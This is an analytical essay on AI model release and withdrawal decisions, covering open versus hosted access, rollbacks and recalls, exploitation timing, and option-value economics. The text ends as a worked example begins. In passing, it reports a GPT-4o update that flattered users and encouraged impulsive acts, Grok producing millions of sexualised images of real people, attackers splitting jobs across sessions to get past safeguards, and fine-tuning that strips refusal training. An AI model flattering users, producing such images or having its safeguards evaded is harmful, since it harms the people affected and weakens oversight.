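# Fast harms and slow benefits in decisions to release or withdraw AI models

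## How AI models are released and taken back

Companies that build AI models decide when to release them, to whom, and in what form. Some benefits of a released model, in medicine or the wider economy, take years to build up, while some harms can come within days, for instance when a criminal uses the model to break into a company's network. This difference in speed matters when deciding whether to release a model, widen access to it later, or take it back. Whether taking a model back works depends on how it was released.

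OpenAI faced this kind of release decision in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from the discovery of its target (the molecule in the body that it acts on) to approval in the United States. At that pace, a drug whose target a scientist finds with the model's help in 2026 would be approved around 2036 to 2041. Someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen could ask the same model questions on the day they get access.

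OpenAI at first opened GPT-Rosalind only to organisations in the United States that passed a review of their research, governance and security. In September 2026 it extended access to eligible organisations worldwide. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the safety documentation for a later version, the company trained that version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies on controlled access as the primary safeguard.

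### What a provider controls

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has about 753 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it, and train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classifies models as open or closed by whether the public can download their weights.

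Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users receive only the model's answers, so every use passes through machines the provider controls. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, lists ways to use this control. The provider can block a user or everyone outside an approved list, cap the number of requests per hour, and filter out answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus. It can also switch off fine-tuning or cut the model's connection to the web. It can pull the model from the market and, in an extreme case, cut the power to the machines.

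A provider can combine these measures and apply them to some customers but not others. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a company learns that agents running on its model are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company cuts the number of requests customers can make, but exempts emergency services and energy firms on a list it drew up beforehand. It then spends several months identifying the culprits before lifting the cap.

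Hosted access also lets the provider keep records and change the model. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A provider can also fix a fault for every user at once. However, skilled attackers may evade the monitoring, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards with the provider's own fine-tuning tools.

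Once the weights are public, the provider loses nearly all of these controls. Filters and usage caps run on its servers, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains in the weights, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to train it away. They call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't recall the copies on other people's machines. Z.ai co-wrote that framework and publishes open-weight models itself, so this is an admission against its own interest. The company conceded much the same about GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

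### From internal use to open weights

Developers can keep a model in-house, give it away, or choose an option in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels from fully closed to fully open, each with a different tradeoff between concentrating power and limiting risk. Five levels are enough to show what a developer can still reverse.

At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model. The developer can stop it, retrain it or delete it without asking anyone. But if the weights are stolen, the developer cannot recover them, just as it cannot recover published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

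A developer can next give selected partners access, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind. It can later end a partner's access, but it cannot take back what the partner has already learned or made with the model. The developer can cut off access itself only while the model runs on its own servers. If a partner has its own copy of the weights, the developer depends on the partner to delete it, so *Deployment Corrections* urges care with such arrangements.

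With hosted access for everyone, the developer keeps the same technical powers but finds them harder to use, because customers lose the products and routines they have built around a model when it is withdrawn. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of people in mind when it objected to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The governance literature calls hosted access, whether for partners or the public, "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the researcher Toby Shevlane introduced the term for offering a model's capabilities through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

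The developer can also publish the weights and try to limit misuse by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, supplying a separate program that screens requests, or attaching conditions in a licence. OpenAI took some of these steps with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that even versions fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability.

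Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company launched the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled settings. Z.ai spent two more weeks on safety evaluation and published the weights on 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* that the licence allows commercial use and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

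Z.ai can now reverse very little of this. It can shut down its own hosted version and ask Hugging Face, the website that carries the files, to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such removals as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers but a weak one to determined people, who can look for a copy elsewhere. Copies were plentiful within days. By 6 September, the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads and listed 37 compressed versions.

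At the open end of the range, the developer publishes the weights with few restrictions, for example under the MIT licence, a short software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the work. Some developers also publish the training data and code. Weights published with safeguards are almost as hard to take back, because licence conditions give the developer a legal claim against a company it can find, but criminals will ignore them. Reversibility therefore stays fairly high up to and including hosted access for everyone, then drops almost to nothing once the weights are published, whatever safeguards accompany them.

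Not everyone can use a model as soon as it is published. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a model available, from access, which is whether people can use it in practice. They estimate that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost at least $200,000, although users can rent computing power instead. Because of such costs, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else. Expensive hardware may slow the spread of a dangerous model, but it does not help the developer take the model back.

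### Release, rollback, suspension and recall

A release makes a model available to people outside its developer. A model can have more than one release. For example, GLM-5.3's developer first gave the model to security partners, then released its weights publicly two weeks later.

A rollback replaces a deployed model or update with an earlier version, so that users keep a working service. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, watched the early signals over the weekend, and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which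 quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A suspension temporarily switches off access to a model while someone examines a concern. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 turned out to be a suspension. The company disabled the model on 12 June 2026 after a US government order, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that the company restored it on 1 July. A recall takes a released model back from its users, either by suspension or permanently, so every suspension is a recall. A rollback is not a recall, because users get another version in place of the one they lose.

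A rollback helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. *Deployment Corrections* allows for the possibility that a new method of attack also works on older versions, in which case the developer may have to withdraw those too. All of these remedies depend on hosted access. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version or recommend an older one, but each person with a copy decides whether to switch.

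### Timing asymmetry

Timing asymmetry is the difference between how fast a release's benefits arrive and how fast its harms arrive. One way to put a number on it is to take the time by which half of the eventual benefit has arrived, T_B, and the time by which half of the eventual harm has arrived, T_H, and to subtract:

timing asymmetry = T_B − T_H

If half of a drug-discovery model's benefit arrives within 12 years and half of its harm within six months, the asymmetry is 11.5 years. It is negative for a model whose benefits arrive before its harms.

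The formula leaves out how large a harm is, how likely it is, and whether anyone can undo it. People can easily confuse these with speed, because the case most of them picture, a devastating cyberattack in the week of a release, is fast, large and permanent.

A burst of spam in the days after a release is a fast harm, but mostly a nuisance. *Deployment Corrections* mentions a much slower kind of harm, in which job losses in critical industries gradually leave a society more vulnerable. That harm could take years to show and still do more damage than the spam.

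How soon a harm could begin is also a separate question from how likely it is. After the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports the warning but also cites early tests of other open-weight models, which suggest that the alarm may exceed the threat. People on both sides could agree that any attacks would begin within days of publication and still disagree about how likely a serious one was. Similarly, vetting customers for GPT-Rosalind makes biological misuse less likely, but a customer who got through the vetting could begin misusing the model just as quickly.

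How quickly a harm happens doesn't determine whether it can be reversed, though people often confuse the two. The GPT-4o update did its harm within a weekend, and OpenAI had undone the change about four days after completing it. The rollback repaired the model, but anyone who had already acted on its encouragement still had to live with the result. Some slow harms can't be repaired even to that extent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how small increases in risk from successive open-weight releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable alone. If ten releases over five years each added half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, together they would add about five points, and by the time anyone noticed the total, the developers could not withdraw any of the ten.

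## How fast benefits and harms arrive

Some benefits of a model arrive quickly, and some harms arrive slowly. A programmer can save an hour of work on the day a coding model comes out, while people who leave more and more of their work to models may lose skills over a decade. The speed depends mostly on how much work remains once someone has access to a model and how many other people have to approve that work.

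### From access to gain

*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan from a joint project with Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, divides the path from a technology to its effects into stages. Invention produces a method or capability, such as a large language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion begins with early adopters, for instance individuals who make simple apps with AI, and continues as people and organisations adapt to the technology. Releasing a model completes only part of this path. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades, because institutions change more slowly than software.

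Electric motors are the usual precedent for slow benefits. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a motor gained little until they redesigned their factories around the new machines. For AI, *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) lists building data infrastructure, retraining staff and redesigning processes as the investments that turn early losses into gains. An insurer that wants a model to settle claims, for example, has to connect it to old records, test its decisions against past cases, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and train its staff for different work.

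In medicine, outside checks add to the delay. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, including laboratory work, trials in patients and a regulator's review. A better model may shorten the search for a promising molecule, but researchers who want to know whether patients are healthier after two years on the drug still have to wait two years.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a technology like AI can look disappointing in its early years. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and ten of them spend a year cleaning up data and redesigning work for a new AI system. Official statistics count their hours as an input but largely miss what they built, so the company's measured productivity falls by about a tenth. Later the system raises sales, and because the statistics largely missed the investment behind it, they overstate productivity growth. Plotted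 over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

After counting this kind of hidden investment in computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. An earlier version of their paper (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) found that the effects for AI were still "small but growing".

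Some of the early dip is real, though. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data on industrial AI, in which adoption disrupted production in the short run but most firms improved in the medium term.

Recent surveys of companies are consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but they can't show that productivity will later rise. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported that it had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

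Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US finance executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and got a slightly more positive result. The executives' figures implied that AI raised productivity by about 0.6% in 2025. The two surveys are compatible if a minority of firms had most of the gains. The executives also perceived larger gains than their own revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues suggest the revenue is still to come, but the executives may also be too optimistic.

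Most firms have not invested much. In the same survey, the median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and most AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training. Companies can adopt AI faster than they could electric motors because they can rent it, signing up in an afternoon, but they still have to reorganise their work. Both surveys took place before most of the 2026 models were released. Those models can do far more, so the gains may already be larger.

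Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy differ widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will raise US total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) by at most 0.66% over ten years. In another forecast, generative AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, or about 16% over a decade. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Someone deciding on a release therefore has to guess both the size and the timing of the slow benefits.

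### From access to harm

Computer security has some of the best data on how quickly attackers act. When someone discloses a software flaw, it usually gets an entry in a public catalogue that both defenders and attackers can read. Security companies measure the time from that publication to the first known attack. This differs from the time between a model's release and an attack made with it, but it shows how fast attackers act once they have an opportunity.

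Estimates of how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure depend heavily on which flaws a company counts. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days for serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). It tracked 43 newly exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security company VulnCheck, covered 495 flaws first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. Some of these had been public for a long time. The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For about 23% of the flaws, attacks began on or before the day of publication.

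Google's security firm Mandiant measures the time from the release of a patch, the update that fixes a flaw, to the first attacks on that flaw. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the average at minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically start before the patch exists. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so most of the fall came before AI models were much good at hacking.

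A case from November 2026 illustrates how quickly attacks can begin. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system, after cataloguing a batch of flaws in it. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, all from 12 internet addresses.

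Attackers ignore most flaws, however. VulnCheck (2026) found that they had exploited barely 1% of those disclosed in 2025. Garrity reports that in the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4% of the number newly published. The share that attackers ever exploit could be higher, because they sometimes first exploit a flaw years after its publication.

AI has helped people find many more flaws, but so far the number under attack has not grown to match. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the CVE catalogue gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November. Garrity counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 (2026) saw the same pattern in the second quarter, when serious disclosures doubled from a year earlier to 8,539 and newly exploited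 flaws held roughly steady at 40. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could identify as found with AI's help, which suggests that such flaws are no more dangerous than others.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is less reassuring and concludes that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of both discovery and exploitation. This is compatible with the VulnCheck data, in which attacks come sooner but are not much more numerous. The steady numbers do not prove that models have little effect on attackers, since Garrity also warns that evidence of attacks often surfaces late.

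Attackers also face delays, because they have to choose a target, find a way in and turn the access into money. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and humans still chose the targets in the documented cases. Some attackers had to split a malicious job across several AI sessions to get past safeguards. Someone who asks a model about pathogens would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill before they could hurt anyone. But an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce, and can succeed even if most attempts fail.

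Image abuse needs even less preparation. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs. Requests rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, posted an altered picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

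The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised depictions of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children and estimated about three million. X restricted the image feature to paying users on 8 January and tightened the restrictions the following week.

Other tools could already make such images, so the added harm came largely from putting such a tool on a huge social network, where anyone could use it and see what others had made. The surge followed a celebrity's post rather than the release of a new model, so a provider that watches only the first days after a release could miss a similar one.

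AI-made expense fraud arrived more slowly. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an image model that could produce realistic documents with readable text. Within about a week, UTS's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025), an article from an Australian university, warned about forged financial records. AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, found no AI-made fakes among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. By September, AI-made fakes made up about 14% of those it flagged, according to PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem for Businesses* (2025). By mid-May 2026 the share was 70.8%.

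These percentages make the harm look larger than it was. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* quotes AppZen's co-founder, who called fake receipts "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts, and explains that earlier fraudsters used templates. AI therefore partly replaced an older method of cheating, and dishonest employees took more than a year to switch. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that the 70.8% figure is based on 1,471 AI-made receipts worth $148,143 in total, or about $100 each.

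### Fast benefits and slow harms

Many people benefit from a model on the first day. Yotzov and colleagues review studies that found large productivity gains from AI in customer support, writing, legal analysis and programming. One person can do these tasks with a chatbot without waiting for an employer to reorganise. They also report that around half of individuals use AI, and that about half of this use is outside work. Surveys of company productivity don't measure benefits such as helping a parent with a tax form or a student with a proof.

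Even with coding help, the standard example of a fast benefit, a programmer may gain sooner than the employer. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that AI-assisted software development is still at the bottom of its J-curve, because companies adopted the tools before they had good ways to specify and check what the tools produce. A programmer who writes code twice as fast saves time immediately, but if colleagues then spend longer finding the mistakes, the company won't see much of that gain until it improves its checking.

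Slow harms get less attention than attacks and are harder to study. *Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity, cites research on AI addiction and a high school mathematics study that found generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. A pupil who lets a model do the homework may get better marks that week, but the gap in understanding appears only in a later exam taken without the model.

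One study reviewed by Yotzov and colleagues estimates that generative AI cut the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. Another finds almost no effect on jobs or pay in Denmark. If the American estimate is right and firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they save on wages immediately but could run short of experienced people years later.

Power can also concentrate slowly. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical firm rents its AI, while the companies that supply it make the heavy investments. As a customer builds more of its work around a supplier's model each year, leaving gets harder and the supplier gains more say over prices and terms. This may happen too gradually to ever look like an incident. Restricting access to prevent fast misuse could make this concentration worse, since fewer organisations would control the most capable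 models.

A fast harm is usually easier to trace to a particular product than a slow benefit. Grok posted its images publicly from its own account, so journalists could count them day by day and write about the women in them. An average productivity gain of 0.6% comes from many tools at many firms, and nobody can say how much any one model contributed. People reviewing a release are therefore likely to have better evidence of the harm than of the benefit, even when the benefit is larger.

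There are exceptions on both sides. One study that Yotzov and colleagues cite found that firms whose workers were highly exposed to AI gained 5% in relative value in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. That gain is easy to date, but it reflects what investors expected to earn later. *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026) reports an FBI figure that Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, but nobody has tied those losses to any one release.

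### How the balance changes over time

A simple calculation shows what the difference in speed can do to a release's record. Suppose that a model's benefits rise towards 10 units a year and its harms towards 4 units a year, in whatever common unit one uses to compare them. Both start at zero, and the harms rise much faster:

benefit per year = 10 × (1 − e^(−t/3))

harm per year = 4 × (1 − e^(−t/0.1))

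Here t is the time since release in years, and 3 and 0.1 are time constants, the number of years a flow takes to reach about 63% of its final level. The harms reach that level in about five weeks and the benefits in three years. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) similarly models a firm's gain from AI as a long-run gain multiplied by a function that rises from zero to one after adoption.

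Adding up each flow from the day of release and subtracting the harms from the benefits gives the cumulative balance:

balance = 6t − 30 × (1 − e^(−t/3)) + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−10t))

| Time since release | Total benefit | Total harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 3.6 | −2.1 |
| 18 months | 3.2 | 5.6 | −2.4 |
| About 3.2 years | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 5 years | 25.7 | 19.6 | +6.1 |

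Early results can therefore make a release look harmful even when it is good on balance. The total keeps getting worse for about a year and a half, so a reviewer who checks after three months and again after a year sees a growing loss. If the provider withdraws the model after that year, and this stops both the benefits and the harms, the provider is left with a loss of 2.1 units and gives up a net gain of about 8.2 units over the next four years.

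But a bad release can look almost the same at first. If the benefits rise towards 3 units a year instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, the balance after three months is −0.6 instead of −0.5. After five years it is −11.9. A provider can tell very little from the early balance about which of the two releases it has made, so waiting for the benefits is no better as a general rule than withdrawing at the first loss. The provider needs other evidence about the later benefits, such as whether hospitals or firms have begun the work that would produce them.

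The result also depends on harms continuing at 4 units a year. If defenders adapt and the harms fade, the balance turns positive sooner. Discounting, which gives later gains less weight, would make it turn positive later.

The sum also doesn't show whether anyone can repair the early harm. The 3.6 units from the first year could be stolen money that banks refund, or they could be deaths. The balance after five years is +6.1 in both cases, but later gains can make up for the victims' losses only in the first. Even then, victims may not be compensated, because those who benefit in year five are often different people from those hurt in week five. A severe enough early harm could also prevent the later benefits, for example by destroying the hospitals or firms that would have produced them.

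## What waiting is worth in a cost-benefit analysis

The running balance above gives a unit of benefit in year five the same weight as a unit of harm in week five. Most analysts would give the later unit less weight, stop counting at some date, and multiply an uncertain loss by its probability. When harms come first, those choices can decide whether a release looks worthwhile.

Waiting also changes the cost-benefit calculation, because a developer who waits may learn whether the model is dangerous. The value of this information depends on where it comes from and on whether anyone can reverse the release.

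### Discounting, the horizon and one large loss

Two reasons to discount later effects are that money in hand can earn interest and that a benefit expected in ten years may never arrive. With a discount rate r, an effect t years away gets a weight of e^(−rt). A drug approved 12 years from now counts for 55% of its value at a rate of 5% a year, and for 30% at 10%. Money stolen a month after the release counts for more than 99% of its value at either rate.

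Discounting changes the balance of the release in the earlier table as follows:

| Horizon | No discounting | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| 5 years | +6.1 | +4.7 | +3.6 |
| 10 years | +31.5 | +22.1 | +15.5 |

Here the horizon matters more than the discount rate. At all three rates, a reviewer would reject the release when counting three years of benefits and harms but accept it when counting ten. If the benefits and harms continued forever, the release would be worthwhile at any discount rate below about 55%. But a long horizon can overstate a model's benefits. If most users switch to a better model after three years, that model produces most of the benefits in years four to ten.

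Suppose the same release also carries some chance of an irreparable one-time loss of 200 units in its first days. Discounting barely shrinks this loss, because it comes so early, but it shrinks the benefits that would have to make up for it. Over five years without discounting, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is below 3.0%. At a 10% discount rate, the limit falls to 1.8%. Over ten years, the limits are 15.7% without discounting and 7.8% with it.

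Under these limits, a 1% chance of losing 200 units counts as no worse than a certain loss of 2. Many people would accept a certain loss of more than 2 to avoid a possible disaster. Waiting can be justified even for people who are not averse to risk, as economists showed in the 1970s in work on roads and forests.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Henry (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*) independently worked out what a planner loses by acting too early. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

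*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains the idea with a two-period model, and a simplified version of it shows why. Suppose a government can build a road through a forest this year or next. If it builds now, the road earns 10 units in the first year. After that, there is a 60% chance that the road is worth 50 units and a 40% chance that the forest turns out to be precious and the road does a net 40 units of damage. On average, these later outcomes are worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 14 units.

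Building now is therefore worth 24 units. If the government waits a year and learns nothing, it will build next year based on the same average and get 14 units, so it should build now. But suppose biologists can find out during the year how precious the forest is. The government will then build only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 units, 6 more than building now.

The prospect of learning raised the value of waiting from 14 to 30. The difference of 16 is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. It equals the 40% chance of damage times the 40 units the government would avoid. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

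Acting now can still be better than waiting once option value is counted, as Arrow and Fisher accepted in 1974. If the road earned 20 units in its first year, building now would be worth 34, and the government should go ahead despite the chance of regret. Fisher and Hanemann add that option value is not a separate benefit, because an analyst who has allowed for the better decision next year has already counted it.

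Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether the prospect of better information always makes people more cautious. He found that for an irreversible, all-or-nothing choice, the prospect always favours waiting, because only someone who hasn't yet committed can benefit from the information.

The answer can change when people choose how much to commit. Epstein gives the example of someone who divides their wealth between spending now and saving for an uncertain return. Expecting better information gives them a reason to save more, because they can't get back money they have spent. It also gives them a reason to spend more now, because they will invest their savings more wisely later and so need to save less. Overall, they save more if their aversion to risk is low and less if it is high.

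Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar limit for a potentially toxic substance. The prospect of scientific progress justifies cutting consumption early only if people's prudence, a measure of how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) replied that economists had read such conditions too strictly, in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. The conditions guarantee the cautious result, but that result can also hold without them, and Narain and colleagues considered real exceptions to it rare.

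Publishing a model's weights is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case, since a developer can't publish them a little and then take them back. His exceptions are more relevant to choices of degree, such as how many customers to admit to a hosted model. But all of this assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone uses the model.

### Learning from time or from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) made that assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, each sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, because they reason that a more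 capable tool does more harm when misused.

Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever come. In the paper's numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

For a sector where the two technologies differ only in quality, a planner should adopt the new one when

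Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μλ is the current yearly chance of a disaster, and η is the chance of being stuck after one. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which is all future output from the old technology plus any damage beyond what the new one still produces. δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the two technologies' growth rates.

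Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. It should usually speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. The example assumes a 4% discount rate, 2% growth with the old technology, a 50% chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

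Faster growth from a new technology can justify adopting it more slowly, because it makes a disaster worse and makes a short delay matter less, since most of the benefit lies far in the future. The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate. The formula divides lasting damage by the discount rate minus the growth rate (ρ − g_N). With a discount rate of 4%, this multiplies the damage by 71 when growth is 2.6% and by 500 when growth is 3.8%. The higher figure depends on a gap of only 0.2 percentage points, and few people would want to base 60 years of policy on that.

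The result also reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, in which case faster growth speeds up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that nobody knows the values of these parameters. Their model is also about whole sectors changing technology over decades, so a developer can't use it to decide how many weeks to hold back one AI model.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that learning about harms depends on adoption. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses it. Gans calls this "learning by doing", and learning that needs no adoption "lab learning".

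Suppose that AI yields 10 units of benefit per period if everyone adopts it, and that there is a 30% chance that it also does 40 units of damage per period. On average, the first period brings 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2. Full adoption reveals whether the harm is real, and people can then drop the technology if it is. If units in the second period count for 90% as much as units in the first, the second period adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, for a total of 4.3. A planner should therefore adopt AI despite expecting an initial loss. If people couldn't drop it, full adoption would lose 3.8 units on average over the two periods.

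Gans compares first-period adoption with what a planner would choose if learning were impossible. An optimist here is a planner who expects the benefits to exceed the harms on average, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
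| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that the chance to learn gives an optimist a reason to go slower when a step is irreversible. A developer that plans to publish its weights is normally an optimist in this sense, or it would have no reason to publish them. The main disagreement is about how much a society can learn without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they leave learning from early use for later work. Gans replies that laboratory tests may miss how people change their behaviour. For example, researchers can test whether a chatbot writes good essays, but not whether pupils will lose motivation or find new ways to study.

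Fisher and Hanemann discussed the same split in 1985 and treated it as a question of fact. An oil company can find out whether there is oil under the seabed only by drilling, but biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development it takes to learn. If a few exploratory wells are enough, the company doesn't need to drill the whole field.

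How much a developer can learn by delaying an AI model's release depends on the harm. Testers can find out before release whether a model can write a working attack on a known flaw, but only real use shows whether criminals will choose it over the tools they already have. Hosted access lets a provider observe some of that use and still switch the model off. Gans recommended something similar in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), arguing for small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than a pause in development. Hosting can't show everything people would do if they had the weights, but the developer can test some of it by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

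Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it earlier than a social planner would. They suggest taxing use in risky sectors, or barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models how AI companies time their releases. A company can make cheap patches that are easy to reverse, or a costly "pivot", such as a new base model, that is harder to undo. It also decides how often to publish performance and safety results. The theory predicts long waits, bursts of patches and occasional big launches, with companies publishing less just before a launch. This schedule maximises the company's value, but Buhai does not calculate whether it is good for anyone else. Outsiders might most want safety results just before a launch, when the theory predicts the fewest.

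### A three-month hosted window

A worked example can put these ideas together for one release. A developer can publish a model's weights now or offer hosted access for three months first. The numbers are invented, in the same kind of common unit as before:

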